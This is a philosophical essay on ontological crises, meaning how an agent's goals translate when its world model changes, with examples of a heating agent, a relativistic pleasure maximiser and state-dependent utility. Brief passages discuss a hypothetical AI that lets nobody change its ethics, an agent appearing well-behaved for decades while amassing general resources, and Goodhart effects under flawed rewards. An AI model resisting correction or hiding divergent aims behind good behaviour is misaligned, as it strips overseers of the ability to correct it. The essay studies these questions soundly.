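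Quine's argument rests on speakers' dispositions, which already include what they would say in situations that never arise. Neither Peirce's correction of 1905 nor the hope that more fieldwork will settle the matter therefore affects it. Quine's manuals resemble value translations that agree on all possible options. The later Peirce would say that such translations are the same, while Quine says that they conflict but that neither is correct. Which of them is right makes no difference to an agent choosing what to do.

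It matters more for the copper, where the old agent's dispositions are easy to confuse with the new agent's. U1 and U2 both fit everything the old agent was disposed to do in a room of air, but the new agent's dispositions depend on which one it adopts. If Quine is right, there may be no fact about which one restates the old goal, even though there is a fact about which one the new agent uses. The designer can then find out what the new agent will do with copper and still have no basis for calling it a mistake.

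Gareth Evans gave one of the most serious replies in *Identity and Predication* (1975). He pointed out that a manual only has to pair up sentences, but speakers understand sentences they have never heard before, and a theory of what their words mean should explain how. Suppose they accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit and reject it for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they should have accepted it both times, since the foot is white and in plain view. The second linguist can reply that "white" here means "part of a white rabbit". But the speakers also call huts white, so the word needs another meaning for huts. The ordinary translation covers both uses with one rule, which Evans took to describe an ability the speakers really have.

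Quine could answer that a single rule is tidier for us but proves nothing about the speakers. That seems too quick if something in the speakers' heads works by one rule, because then the tidier theory is also the true one. This reply counts against a patched translation that measures temperature by particle energy in gases and by heat flow in metals. But it gives no reason to prefer U1 or U2 as a translation of values, because each applies a single rule throughout.

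Evans's approach might still help if someone inspected the inside of the machine. Code that adds up the energies of particles is evidence for U1, while a probe that rests in the gas until no more heat flows is evidence for U2. The old agent's choices in air would not reveal which mechanism it uses. It is less clear whether the mechanism settles what the designer wanted, since an engineer may have added up energies only because that was an easy way to get the temperature of air.

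### From telescopes to choices

Laudan and Leplin argue in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that any judgment that two theories agree on every observation is relative to the time it is made. One reason is that instruments improve. Another is that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, and scientists revise those assumptions.

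Astronomy has an example of what better instruments can do. In Tycho Brahe's system the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, and it puts the planets in the same places in the sky as Copernicus's system does. But if the Earth moves, the nearer stars should seem to shift a little over the year. Tycho looked for this shift with instruments accurate to about a minute of arc and found nothing. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about a third of a second of arc, nearly two hundred times smaller than the limit of Tycho's instruments.

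Much of this carries over to choices. The options a machine has can change over time, and so can its beliefs about what each option would do. Two translations that agree now can therefore come to disagree even if the machine gains no new tool. Suppose the heating machine has always had a valve that it believes releases nitrogen. It then learns that the valve releases mercury, a metal that U1, as with copper, would read as tens of thousands of degrees above the set temperature. U1 now counts against turning a valve that the machine could have turned at any time. U2 does not, because it reads mercury at room temperature as being at room temperature.

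The comparison with astronomy works less well in another respect, because a goal influences which options its owner acquires, while neither Tycho's theory nor Copernicus's influenced which telescopes people built. A machine running on U1 has no reason to look for copper, since by its own measure copper would push the room far above the set temperature. A long record without disagreement is therefore weaker evidence that two goals are the same than it would be for two theories in astronomy.

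Laudan and Leplin's second argument, which may be more useful here, is that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. Suppose a broad theory implies one of two rivals but not the other, and also implies something unrelated that turns out to be true. That success supports the broad theory, and through it the rival it implies, even though the two rivals agree on every observation.

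Something similar could work for goals. One possible rule is to replace each old term with whatever plays the same part in the new theory. Under this rule, a table still counts as solid after we learn that its atoms are mostly empty space, as almost anyone would want. Applied to temperature, the rule favours U2. If the designers tried it on a few dozen other terms and approved of the results, they would have some reason to prefer U2 before anyone had any copper. They would need to trust their own judgement of those results, though, and somebody who put more weight on the original wording might judge them differently.

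André Kukla, a critic of Laudan and Leplin, discusses a way to construct a rival to any theory that no new instrument could ever expose in *Does Every Theory Have Empirically Equivalent Rivals?* (1996). Under the rival, the world obeys the original theory whenever someone is observing and obeys different laws the rest of the time. Laudan and Leplin regard such constructions as tricks that depend on the original theory, and in physics that seems reasonable. The same method applied to goals gives a function that agrees with U wherever the agent's actions can make a difference and differs from it everywhere else. This looks less like a trick, because people do have preferences that no choice can reveal. Someone may care a great deal whether a friend who died years ago was in pain at the end, though nothing they do now can change it.

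## A pleasure maximiser learns relativity and gains new abilities

A well-known example of an ontological crisis is an agent that maximises pleasure over time and then discovers that time is relative. In Newtonian physics, time passes at the same rate for everyone, so an hour of pleasure is an hour for everybody. In special relativity, a clock on a fast ship runs slow compared with clocks on the planet it left. An hour of pleasure by a passenger's watch therefore lasts more than an hour by the planet's clocks, and the agent's old goal doesn't specify which to use.

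Suppose the agent looks after the people of one planet, each of whom has 80 happy years ahead, and its goal is to maximise the total pleasure of the next 300 years. At least two translations fit this goal. The planet-clock translation measures an experience's duration by clocks on the planet. The own-clock translation measures it by a clock the person carries, and uses the planet's calendar only to fix when the 300 years end. Both translations count 80 happy years for anyone who stays on the planet.

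A traveller's clock runs slower than the planet's by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, so the watch of somebody who spent 80 years on board would be about 0.9 milliseconds slow. This ignores gravity, which makes clocks run faster at cruising height and more than cancels the effect. At 99% of the speed of light the factor is 7.1, so a passenger who travelled for the whole 300 years would age only 42. The journey therefore changes 80 years of pleasure into 300 under the planet-clock translation, but into 42 under the own-clock translation. An agent with the first translation sends happy people travelling, while an agent with the second keeps them at home.

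As long as airliners are the fastest transport, the translations agree for practical purposes on the options the agent has now. The planet-clock translation does give the agent a slight reason to keep people in the air, but one second of discomfort at the airport outweighs the gain from a lifetime of flying a thousand times over.

The same choice of clocks arises for pain. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, accepts that observers in relative motion will measure different durations for the same pain, but points out that they will all agree on its duration by an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer. Mogensen takes this duration, which physicists call the proper time, to be the pain's objective duration. That supports the own-clock translation, but the agent must still make an arbitrary choice about how far a distant traveller has got when the 300 years run out, because observers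 in relative motion disagree about that too.

Mogensen mainly discusses a third candidate, how long an experience feels. People in good moods report that time passes quickly, so if felt duration is what counts, a delightful afternoon might count for less than a mildly pleasant one that seems longer. This translation differs from the other two even over ordinary holidays, without any high-speed space travel. Mogensen argues that no existing account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself. *The subject in subjective time*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the opposite view.

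### Paying for the ship in advance

As with the heating agent's copper, an agent that expects fast ships has to decide whether to pay for them before they exist. Suppose the research would use money that would otherwise give people 1,000 person-years of pleasure. It has a 10% chance of producing a ship for 100 people, and fuel is free. Under the planet-clock translation, each passenger gains 220 years, so the ship is worth 22,000 person-years and the research is worth 2,200 in expectation, more than twice the pleasure given up. Under the own-clock translation, the ship is worth nothing because it is best left on the ground. The translations therefore disagree about whether to fund the research, perhaps decades before any launch. If other people would use the ship whatever the agent thought, the own-clock translation gives the agent a reason to block the research, since each passenger would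 lose 38 years.

This argument applies only if the research has at least about a 4.5% chance of success. Below that, it isn't worth funding under either translation, so the agent makes the same choice today under both. The agent must also have thought of the ship, because one that has learned relativity but never considered fast travel has no reason to treat the research budget as special.

Whether the decision-relevance criterion already covers all this depends on what counts as a choice. If only the next act counts, the translations become different goals on the day of the budget meeting, even though neither has changed. If a choice is a whole policy, they differ as soon as the agent's plan includes what to do with a ship. This is true even when the chance of success is 1% and the agent turns down the research either way, because it would still plan to fill the ship under one translation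 and leave it empty under the other.

Counting whole policies protects the criterion from the objection about capability growth but makes it somewhat less appealing, because nobody can apply it just by looking at today's options. The agent has to work out what it might one day be able to do, and two agents with the same values could disagree about whether two translations differ because they imagine different future abilities.

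An agent that evaluates whole policies also has trouble leaving the question open. De Blanc's abstract says that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can make plans. Wei Dai describes a similar difficulty for people in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. Human values seem undefined for some outcomes, such as those involving unimaginably many people, and it isn't clear how to calculate the expected utility of an action that might lead to one. If the agent leaves the value of "people on a fast ship" undecided, the expected utility of any plan that might lead to such a ship is undefined, however small the chance. That includes carrying on as usual while somebody else does the research.

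De Blanc's condition is stronger than necessary, though. The agent can evaluate every plan under both translations and adopt any plan that is best under both. This is enough for running hospitals and heating houses, but not for the research budget, where no such plan exists.

### Saving up for different things

Foresight can make two translations disagree sooner, but they can also agree for a long time because both first require the agent to acquire the same things. Two neighbours might each save half their salary for thirty years, one to buy a yacht and the other to open an orphanage. Their bank statements would look much the same until the final month. Money, knowledge and energy are useful for almost any purpose. Even an agent that wanted only to move one grain of dust in another galaxy would begin by learning a great deal and collecting fuel.

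The pleasure maximiser is in the same position. Whichever translation it uses, it wants good science, a stable government and plenty of energy. The sums above left out fuel. Even with a perfect engine, getting a ship with just one tonne for each of its 100 passengers up to 99% of the speed of light would take roughly as much energy as the world now uses in 90 years. An agent that wanted such ships might therefore spend generations building power stations, and from the outside it would look like an agent that wanted the energy to heat homes.

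So the two translations may agree for a long time only because of the stage the agent has reached. The agent's own actions can also end the agreement, since the power stations that both translations recommend make the ship possible. Someone who gave the agent more resources because it had behaved well for decades would bring the disagreement closer.

Few resources are completely general. A propulsion laboratory is much more useful to one translation than to the other, so an observer who examined the spending in detail would probably find differences long before a launch. How long the translations agree depends on how much the agent has to do before it needs specialised resources.

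New abilities can also remove a disagreement by adding an option that is best under both translations. If medicine gave everyone 300 happy years, staying at home would score 300 under both, and the agent would have no reason to send anyone anywhere. A slower ship could also remove the disagreement. At 96.4% of the speed of light, a passenger's 80 years last 300 years by the planet's clocks. The journey then scores 300 under the planet-clock translation and still scores 80 under the own-clock one, so, ignoring fuel, neither translation gives anyone a reason to object to it.

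### More options to choose from

Scott Alexander argues that the first effect dominates for moral theories. His Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But Alexander suggests that with unlimited power, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

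He thinks this happens because people learn words such as "happy" and "good" from easy examples. A child hears that the millionaire with a loving family is happy and the prisoner in chronic pain is not, and those examples fit several definitions. One person may come to use "happy" to mean satisfied with life, and another to mean feeling a lot of positive emotion. They could give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that they mean different things. But they may disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, because Scandinavian countries do best when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries do best on positive emotion.

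Alexander took the statistical part of the idea from Thrasymachus's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which explains why the best basketball players aren't the tallest. Suppose success depends equally on two independent qualities. Perhaps ten people are four standard deviations above average on the first, so few that probably none is exceptional on the second. About 500 people are three above average on the first, and one of them may well be two above average on the second, which gives a higher total than being four above on the first and average on the second.

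A small model roughly shows how much this matters for rival translations. Suppose every option has two scores, one for each translation. Both scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An option that scores A under the first translation scores 0.9A on average under the second. Let M(n) be the expected top score among n options. If the agent picks the best option by the first translation, that option scores 0.9M(n) on average under the second. Picking by the second would have given M(n), so the loss under the second translation is 0.1M(n), a tenth of the best attainable expected score, however many options there are.

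There is no simple exact formula for M(n), but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a good approximation for up to 100 million options:

M(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This comes to 1.54 for ten options and 4.87 for a million, so the losses are 0.15 and 0.49 standard deviations. For ten billion options, Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.45, which makes the loss 0.64. The loss rises very slowly with the number of options. The chosen option's average score under the rejected translation rises much more, from 1.39 with ten options to 4.38 with a million. People who favour that translation would therefore much prefer an agent that uses the other translation with a million options to one that uses theirs with ten.

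The agent's choice changes much faster than that. With two options, both translations rank the same one first 86% of the time. In Gwern's simulations, this falls to about half with 70 options, and with a million the translations almost never share a top option, even at a correlation of 0.95. Under a strict reading of the decision-relevance criterion, the two translations are then clearly different, because they nearly always lead to different choices. But the criterion doesn't measure how much is lost when the choice changes. In this model the loss is a tenth of the best available result, which many people would accept to avoid a long argument.

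### When the tails are heavier

The normal distribution keeps the loss small by making extreme scores very rare. Heavier tails, which make such scores more common, can increase the loss in two ways.

One way is by raising the best attainable score. For 10,000 options, Gwern gets an expected maximum of 3.85 from a normal distribution and 49.7 from a log-normal one, where the logarithm of the score is normal. The log-normal maximum is about 22 standard deviations above that distribution's average. If choosing by the wrong translation still lost a tenth of the best attainable score, the loss would be 2.2 standard deviations instead of 0.39. Other distributions have even heavier tails. *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics* notes that if the average is finite, the expected maximum must grow more slowly than the number of options, but it can come arbitrarily close to growing in proportion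 to that number.

Heavier tails can also raise the fraction lost. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, studies hard selection for a score that equals the true value plus an independent error. The same mathematics applies if one translation's score equals the other's plus an independent difference. If value and error are normally distributed, the highest scores come from options with a fairly large amount of both, because an extreme amount of either is so unlikely. Harder selection therefore keeps improving the true value. With heavy tails, a very high score usually comes from an enormous value or an enormous error, but not both. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, almost all of the extra selection goes into finding large errors. The expected true value then rises at first but falls back to the average for unselected options.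 Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the same thing can happen when developers train an AI on a flawed reward.

The planet-clock translation could lead to something similar if the goal had no 300-year limit. A passenger's 80 years would last about 1,800 planetary years at 99.9% of the speed of light and about 5,700 at 99.99%. The number of planetary years has no upper limit, so an agent with enough energy would keep using that energy to increase speed, though under the own-clock translation this would give nobody any extra time.

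A result no better than average still falls short of what Alexander describes. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic", because an average result only puts us back where we started. The reply was that the value can't fall below average if the error is independent of it, but that a very powerful AI putting the world into a random state might still be a disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms that goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies.

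Independence is the weakest assumption in this kind of model. Another reader of the essay pointed out that smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but the connection disappears in a world that contains far more artificial faces than people. An agent with new abilities gets more options of the familiar kind, but also kinds of options that nobody considered when the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, and the old correlation may not hold for them. Alexander raises a similar objection to his own title. People with great grip strength still have fairly strong arms, but a universe of drugged nervous tissue isn't even a good second best for the believer.

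Even if two translations agree exactly about everything excellent and everything terrible, an agent that follows one could still end up with something the other rates as ordinary. This follows from a case in the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, where the error is zero for every option more than one standard deviation from average in true value, and the options in between have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high totals of true value plus error are then far more likely to come from a middling option with a large error than from an excellent one, so however hard anyone selects, the chosen option will probably be middling.

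In the correlation model, having more options needn't make a disagreement serious, but in the heavy-tailed models it could. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for human values. The pleasure maximiser's case is unusual because we can calculate exactly how the difference grows from the formula for the clocks.

### Waiting until the translations part

A pragmatist can accept all of this and still recommend waiting, since most options that would separate two translations will never turn up and working through them all would take too long. This advice is sensible if the agent notices when the translations begin to disagree, the question can still be settled at that point, and the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime.

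The agent can notice the disagreement only if it keeps both translations and compares them. If it adopts the planet-clock translation and deletes the other, it will load the first ship without hesitating. Dai mentions that a person's values may produce more or less random answers in unfamiliar situations, and not just "I don't know". Unlike "I don't know", a confident number gives the agent no warning. Some researchers look for such disagreements by comparing several trained networks.

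A gradual change is also easy to miss. At 1% of the speed of light, the clocks differ by about a day and a half over 80 years, and at 10% they differ by about five months. If engineers make the ships a little faster every year, there may be no obvious moment to stop and decide between the translations.

Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a deliberately hard scenario in which the second condition fails. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds a powerful AI that cares only about people who exist at the present time. The programmer then dies, and the AI lets nobody else change its ethics. Much later, people from Earth begin to settle distant galaxies. Under relativity, which events in those galaxies are happening "now" depends on how the observer is moving. For an AI at the equator, the Earth's rotation alone can shift "now" in a galaxy 2.5 million light years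 away by up to four years in either direction over a day.

Bayesian Investor's first guess is that the AI will use whatever frame of reference it happens to be in. Two copies moving at different speeds might then disagree by centuries about when people in a distant galaxy start to count, even though they agree about all the facts. The AI could instead adopt one standard frame for all its copies, or count only people born early enough for light from their birth to have reached it. It could also conclude that the programmer's rule doesn't serve the programmer's purpose and guess what he would have chosen instead.

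Bayesian Investor thinks the first of these comes closest to what the programmer intended. A commenter prefers the standard frame, since the programmer believed in a single absolute time. They disagree although they invented the programmer and can describe him however they like, so it isn't obvious that he could have settled the matter even if he had lived. He might never have had an intention that covered the case.

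The prospects are better for the pleasure maximiser, because people can already say whether they would count a journey that takes 42 years by their own watch as 300 years of happiness. Most would probably say no. Asking them takes little effort, so it makes more sense to ask now than to wait for the ship.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. In Bayesian Investor's scenario, the AI may have to decide whether to send a self-replicating probe to a distant galaxy, and nobody can catch it after launch. The pleasure maximiser's ship is almost as hard to recall. If the agent switches to the own-clock translation three years after launch and radios the ship to stop, the message gains on the ship at only 1% of the speed of light (as measured from the planet). It therefore arrives 300 years after launch, just as the period ends, when each passenger has already lost the full 38 years.

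Keeping everyone at home until the agent decides is no safer if the planet-clock translation is right, because people who grow old and die on the planet permanently lose the chance to travel, and with it up to 220 years each. Launching does permanent harm under the other translation, so neither choice keeps every option open. The slower ship avoids the problem if anyone can build it, but it is a lucky feature of this example.

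Alexander gives another reason to doubt that the choice will be easier later. He thinks his own morality amounts to following all the train lines at once. Once the lines split, taking any one of them leads him away from the others, so each destination seems repugnant to him. One of his readers drew a conservative conclusion and proposed staying in the region where several moral theories roughly agree. An agent could follow this rule by refusing any option on which its translations disagree. But refusing is also a loss under the planet-clock translation, and the agent would still have to notice where the disagreement starts.

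A commenter on Bayesian Investor's post asks whether an AI that no longer understands how to apply its law should keep using its full power to follow the closest approximation it can find, or stop using its power altogether. The commenter also suggests giving the AI a series of laws from the start, each vaguer than the last, so that it could fall back on the most specific one that still made sense. People who live for 80 years can't wait out a century of reflection, even if stopping sounds cautious. The series of laws might avoid that delay, but somebody would have to write it before the AI started work, and so before seeing which translations recommended different actions.

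## A bet on a wife's survival: values that bets cannot reveal

The pleasure maximiser's two translations agreed while every vehicle was slow, but disagreed once a faster ship was available. Other differences in value stay hidden however many new options are added, as long as the options are all of one kind. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to the statistician Leonard Savage about such a case, in which a man bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. The economist Jacques Drèze printed the exchange in his *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty*, beginning with the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987).

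Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave a method for inferring people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Savage listed conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. The husband in Aumann's example is a problem for this method because the event he bets on, his wife's survival, also changes how much his winnings are worth to him.

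### Two husbands with the same bets

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife is considering an operation he knows. It will either cure her permanently or kill her. Before she agrees to it, Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and every pound will be worth twice as much to him if she lives, because he would enjoy very little without her. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a payment depends on the state of the world when he receives it. His utility for *m* pounds is 2*m* if she lives and *m* if she dies. A bet that leaves him with *a* pounds if she lives and *b* pounds if she dies has an expected utility of ½ × 2*a* + ½ × *b*, or *a* + *b*/2.

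A second man thinks her chance of survival is 2/3 and values money the same whether she lives or dies. To him the same bet is worth ⅔a + ⅓b, or ⅔(a + b/2), which is two-thirds of its value to the first man. Multiplying every value by two-thirds doesn't change the order, so the two men rank all possible bets the same way.

| | Chance she lives | Worth of £1 if she lives | Worth of £1 if she dies | Chance × worth if she lives | Chance × worth if she dies |
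|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second man | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The bets depend only on the ratio between the last two columns, which is 2 to 1 for both men. A man who gave her a one in ten chance of surviving would make the same bets if money were worth 18 times as much to him with her alive. Savage's method always picks the account on which money has the same value in every state, so the decision theorist will tell Mrs Smith that her husband puts her chance at 2/3. If he is the first man, that figure is wrong, and she may agree to an operation she would have refused at even odds.

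Sometimes a husband's bets show the observer that Savage's method does not apply to him. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith becomes more cautious if his wife dies, so that x pounds are then worth √x to him instead of x. He must choose between winning a prize if she dies (a chance of 1/2) and winning it if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw (a chance of 1/10). With a prize of £100 he chooses the second bet, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of £9 he chooses the first, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. Which event he seems to think likelier depends on the size of the prize, and that violates one of Savage's conditions. But a husband so devastated that money would mean nothing to him after her death meets all of the conditions. He never bets on her death, so an observer using Savage's method would conclude that he is certain she will live.

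Savage replied to Aumann that "£50" is an incomplete description, because for Mr Smith, £50 with his wife alive and £50 with his wife dead are different outcomes. This seems right, but Baccelli points out that it creates a problem for the method, which relies on comparisons with bets that produce the same outcome in every state. One of those bets would have to give Mr Smith "£50 with his wife alive" even if the operation had killed her.

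The same problem also arises with money. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives an example with two currencies, based on earlier work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the left wins an election and half a euro if the right wins. A trader doesn't mind whether a one-dollar prize depends on a win for the left or the right. To an analyst who counts in dollars, the trader seems to think the two sides equally likely to win. But the same trader would rather have a one-euro prize depend on a win for the right, because the euro would then buy two dollars. An analyst who counts in euros will conclude that the trader gives the right a 2/3 chance of winning. The trader's choices can't show which analyst is correct, because they don't show which currency is worth the same to the trader whoever wins.

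### Paying for a better chance

Now a doctor offers a treatment that would add 0.3 to Mrs Smith's chance of survival. Each man has £100. Without the treatment, the first man's expected utility is ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 = 150. If he pays c pounds for it, his expected utility is 0.8 × 2(100 − c) + 0.2 × (100 − c), or 1.8(100 − c). This is more than 150 as long as the treatment costs less than about £16.67. The second man believes that the treatment would raise her chance from 2/3 to about 0.97, but he values money the same whether she lives or dies. His expected utility is 100 without the treatment and 100 − c with it, so he pays nothing.

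Neither husband values his wife's survival for itself. The first wants her to live only because he would get more out of his money, and if he had none he wouldn't care. Suppose instead that the second husband places a value k on her survival itself, so that his utility is m + k if she lives and m if she dies. This adds ⅔k to the expected utility of every bet, so his choices among bets cannot reveal k. What he would pay for the treatment does reveal it, because he will now pay up to 0.3k. If k is about 55.6, he will pay up to £16.67, the same as the first husband.

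A second price distinguishes the two men again. If each had £200, the first would pay up to £33.33, because he would have twice as much money to enjoy with her, while the second would still pay up to £16.67.

Drèze had the main idea by 1961. His result applies to people who can influence the events they bet on. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take less care of their property. If people have enough influence, their choices reveal both their probabilities and their values. In Baccelli's version, this holds if the agent can bring about as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent if none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. The Smiths' case has two states, and the lists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) are linearly independent.

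Drèze's observer doesn't even have to see how the agent influences events. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains how hidden influence can show up in bets. In its example, a manager bets on whether her own employee will be promoted. One bet pays her $50 if he is promoted and $100 if he isn't, and the other pays nothing if he is promoted and $100 if he isn't. Someone without influence would choose the first bet unless they were sure he wouldn't be promoted. The manager is indifferent, because with either bet she will not promote him and will collect the $100.

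### What the treatment leaves open

Drèze himself said that the approach doesn't work for states the agent can't influence, such as the weather. He and Aldo Rustichini took the condition for full identification to be that the agent believes he can influence the probability of every state, but Baccelli shows that this isn't enough.

The counterexample has three states, which for the Smiths could be full recovery, partial recovery and death. Suppose Mr Smith can change the risk of death, but the two kinds of recovery always remain equally likely, with probability p each, and he values money the same in all three states. On a rival account, he thinks partial recovery is always three times as likely as full recovery, with probabilities of 3p/2 and p/2. Compared with the first account, he values money twice as much after a full recovery and two-thirds as much after a partial one. Multiplying probability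 by the relative value of money still gives p for each kind of recovery, since p/2 × 2 = p and 3p/2 × ⅔ = p. No bet or treatment available to him can distinguish the two accounts, even though he can influence the probability of every state.

Baccelli also doubts that Drèze's method finds what we were looking for. The method recovers Mr Smith's estimates of his wife's chance of survival given each thing he might do to affect it. If one of those things is a treatment the observer can see, his estimate without treatment is an obvious answer to her question. If the observer can't see what he might do, there may be no good way to single out one estimate as his view of her chances.

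Influence isn't always necessary either. A third husband puts his wife's chance of survival somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by whichever figure makes it look worst. If a bet leaves him better off when she lives, he uses 0.4, and if it leaves him better off when she dies, he uses 0.6. He switches where the two outcomes are equally good for him, and this switch is visible in his choices. If he switches when the two payments are equal, he values money the same either way (leaving out k). If he switches when the payment on her death is twice the other, money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. Baccelli proves a more general version of this and concludes that the problem is worst for agents who maximise expected utility, whom many decision theorists regard as the model of rationality.

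Both solutions assume that the value of money in a given state doesn't depend on which option the agent took. If it does, the original problem recurs for each option. Baccelli thinks such a dependence is hard to make sense of, but guilt may be an example. £80 might be worth less to a widower who refused to pay for the treatment than to one who paid and lost his wife anyway.

### In the waiting room

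The value k also gives us a cleaner test of the decision-relevance criterion, because two value functions can differ over k while the agent's beliefs stay fixed. Two husbands might each give his wife an even chance of survival and value money the same whether she lives or dies, but have a k of 1,000 and −1,000 respectively. They make exactly the same bets. When the doctor offers the treatment, the first would give his last pound to buy it and the second to prevent it. This example has the same structure as the copper case, with the treatment as the new option.

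But Baccelli notes in passing that the bets would work just as well if the operation were already over and Mr Smith were waiting to hear the result. If these two men care only about money and whether their wives survived, one still hopes to hear that his wife is alive and the other that his is dead, yet they now agree on all possible options, because nothing they could ever learn to do will change the outcome.

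It would be very odd to say that their goals became the same when the surgeon finished. A defender of the criterion could avoid this conclusion by also counting options the men had earlier, or would have had if the doctor had come in time, much as Peirce's later use of "would" lets us call an unscratched diamond hard. That restores the difference, but the criterion is then no longer a rule for ignoring whatever can't affect an agent's remaining choices, which was a large part of its appeal.

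We could also just ask the men. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler worked out a formal way to do this, in which Mr Smith compares imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "£50 and she has lived". The chances are stated, so his own beliefs don't matter and his answers reveal his utilities. Dividing these out of his bets leaves his probabilities. Baccelli thinks something like this is the right approach, but it involves asking for preferences that can't be choices. "£100 and she has lived" and "£0 and she has died" each present her fate as certain, and nobody can ever face a choice between two incompatible certainties.

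### Maurice and the holiday he turned down

Mr Smith's doctor could in principle have come a day earlier, but the philosopher John Broome described preferences that could not have been choices whatever anyone had done. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells Broome's story of Maurice. Maurice stays at home when the alternative is Rome, goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home.

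This looks like a violation of transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Maurice replies that staying at home is two different outcomes, because it would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering but not if he had turned down Rome. If these outcomes are Hm and Hr, and the two trips are M and R, his order from best to worst is Hr, R, M, Hm, which has no cycle.

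Broome worries that anyone can use this defence. If an outcome can include whatever the person turned down, no pattern of choices between pairs will violate transitivity. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this problem against moderate Humeans, who say that no single preference is irrational but some sets of preferences are. Broome argues that to give transitivity any force, they would have to say that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference, which would mean calling a single preference irrational.

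Maurice can never choose between Hr and Hm, because Hr is by definition what he gets by turning down Rome, and if he took it over Hm, he would be turning down Hm instead. Broome calls a preference between such outcomes nonpractical. Maurice's other choices still determine this preference. He prefers Hr to R, R to M and M to Hm, so by transitivity he prefers Hr to Hm.

For other people, nothing settles it. Suppose Anna and Paul both like Rome best, then mountaineering, then staying at home. Anna would be more ashamed of turning down the mountains than of turning down Rome, while Paul would be equally relaxed about turning down either. They make the same choice from every pair of holidays and differ only over Hr and Hm.

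But keeping such a difference out of every practical choice is harder than it looks. Suppose Anna has decided to stay at home this year, and can have lunch with a friend who will invite her to Rome or with one who will invite her mountaineering. She would presumably pick the first, while Paul would have no preference. Broome could answer that staying at home after avoiding the second friend is another outcome, so Anna still hasn't chosen between Hr and Hm. That is correct, but her choice of lunch is still good evidence of how she feels about them.

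James Dreier defended moderate Humeans by asking whether a nonpractical preference lies behind Maurice's cycle. On his view, the cycle is rational if Maurice really cares about what he turned down, and would therefore prefer Hr to M, but irrational if he simply hadn't noticed it. Mamou criticises this defence with another example, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, but going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story suggests that she prefers Hr to M.

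Maurice and Mauricette would soon choose differently. If they were offered a mountain holiday in a letter that nobody else would ever see, Maurice could stay at home without looking like a coward, while Mauricette would still go skiing. So a difference that first appears to concern only impossible choices may come from a reason that also affects possible ones. To get a difference in value that affects nothing else, we have to stipulate that there are no such connections.

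### Preference as choice or as a state of mind

A follower of the economist Paul Samuelson might say that Anna and Paul have the same preferences about holidays. In 1938 Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that didn't use utility as a quantity in the mind. It assumed only that choices are consistent, so that if you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you won't buy the second when you could afford the first. In revealed preference theory, which grew out of this proposal, saying that somebody prefers A to B is a claim about what they choose.

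The best argument for this view is that it lets economists avoid relying on any particular theory of the mind. They study shoppers, households and companies, which make decisions in very different ways, and a theory about patterns of choice can be true of all of them. Johanna Thoma defends a version of the view in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists need to know something about people's minds to describe the options as those people see them, but she argues that preferences among those options can still be patterns of choice.

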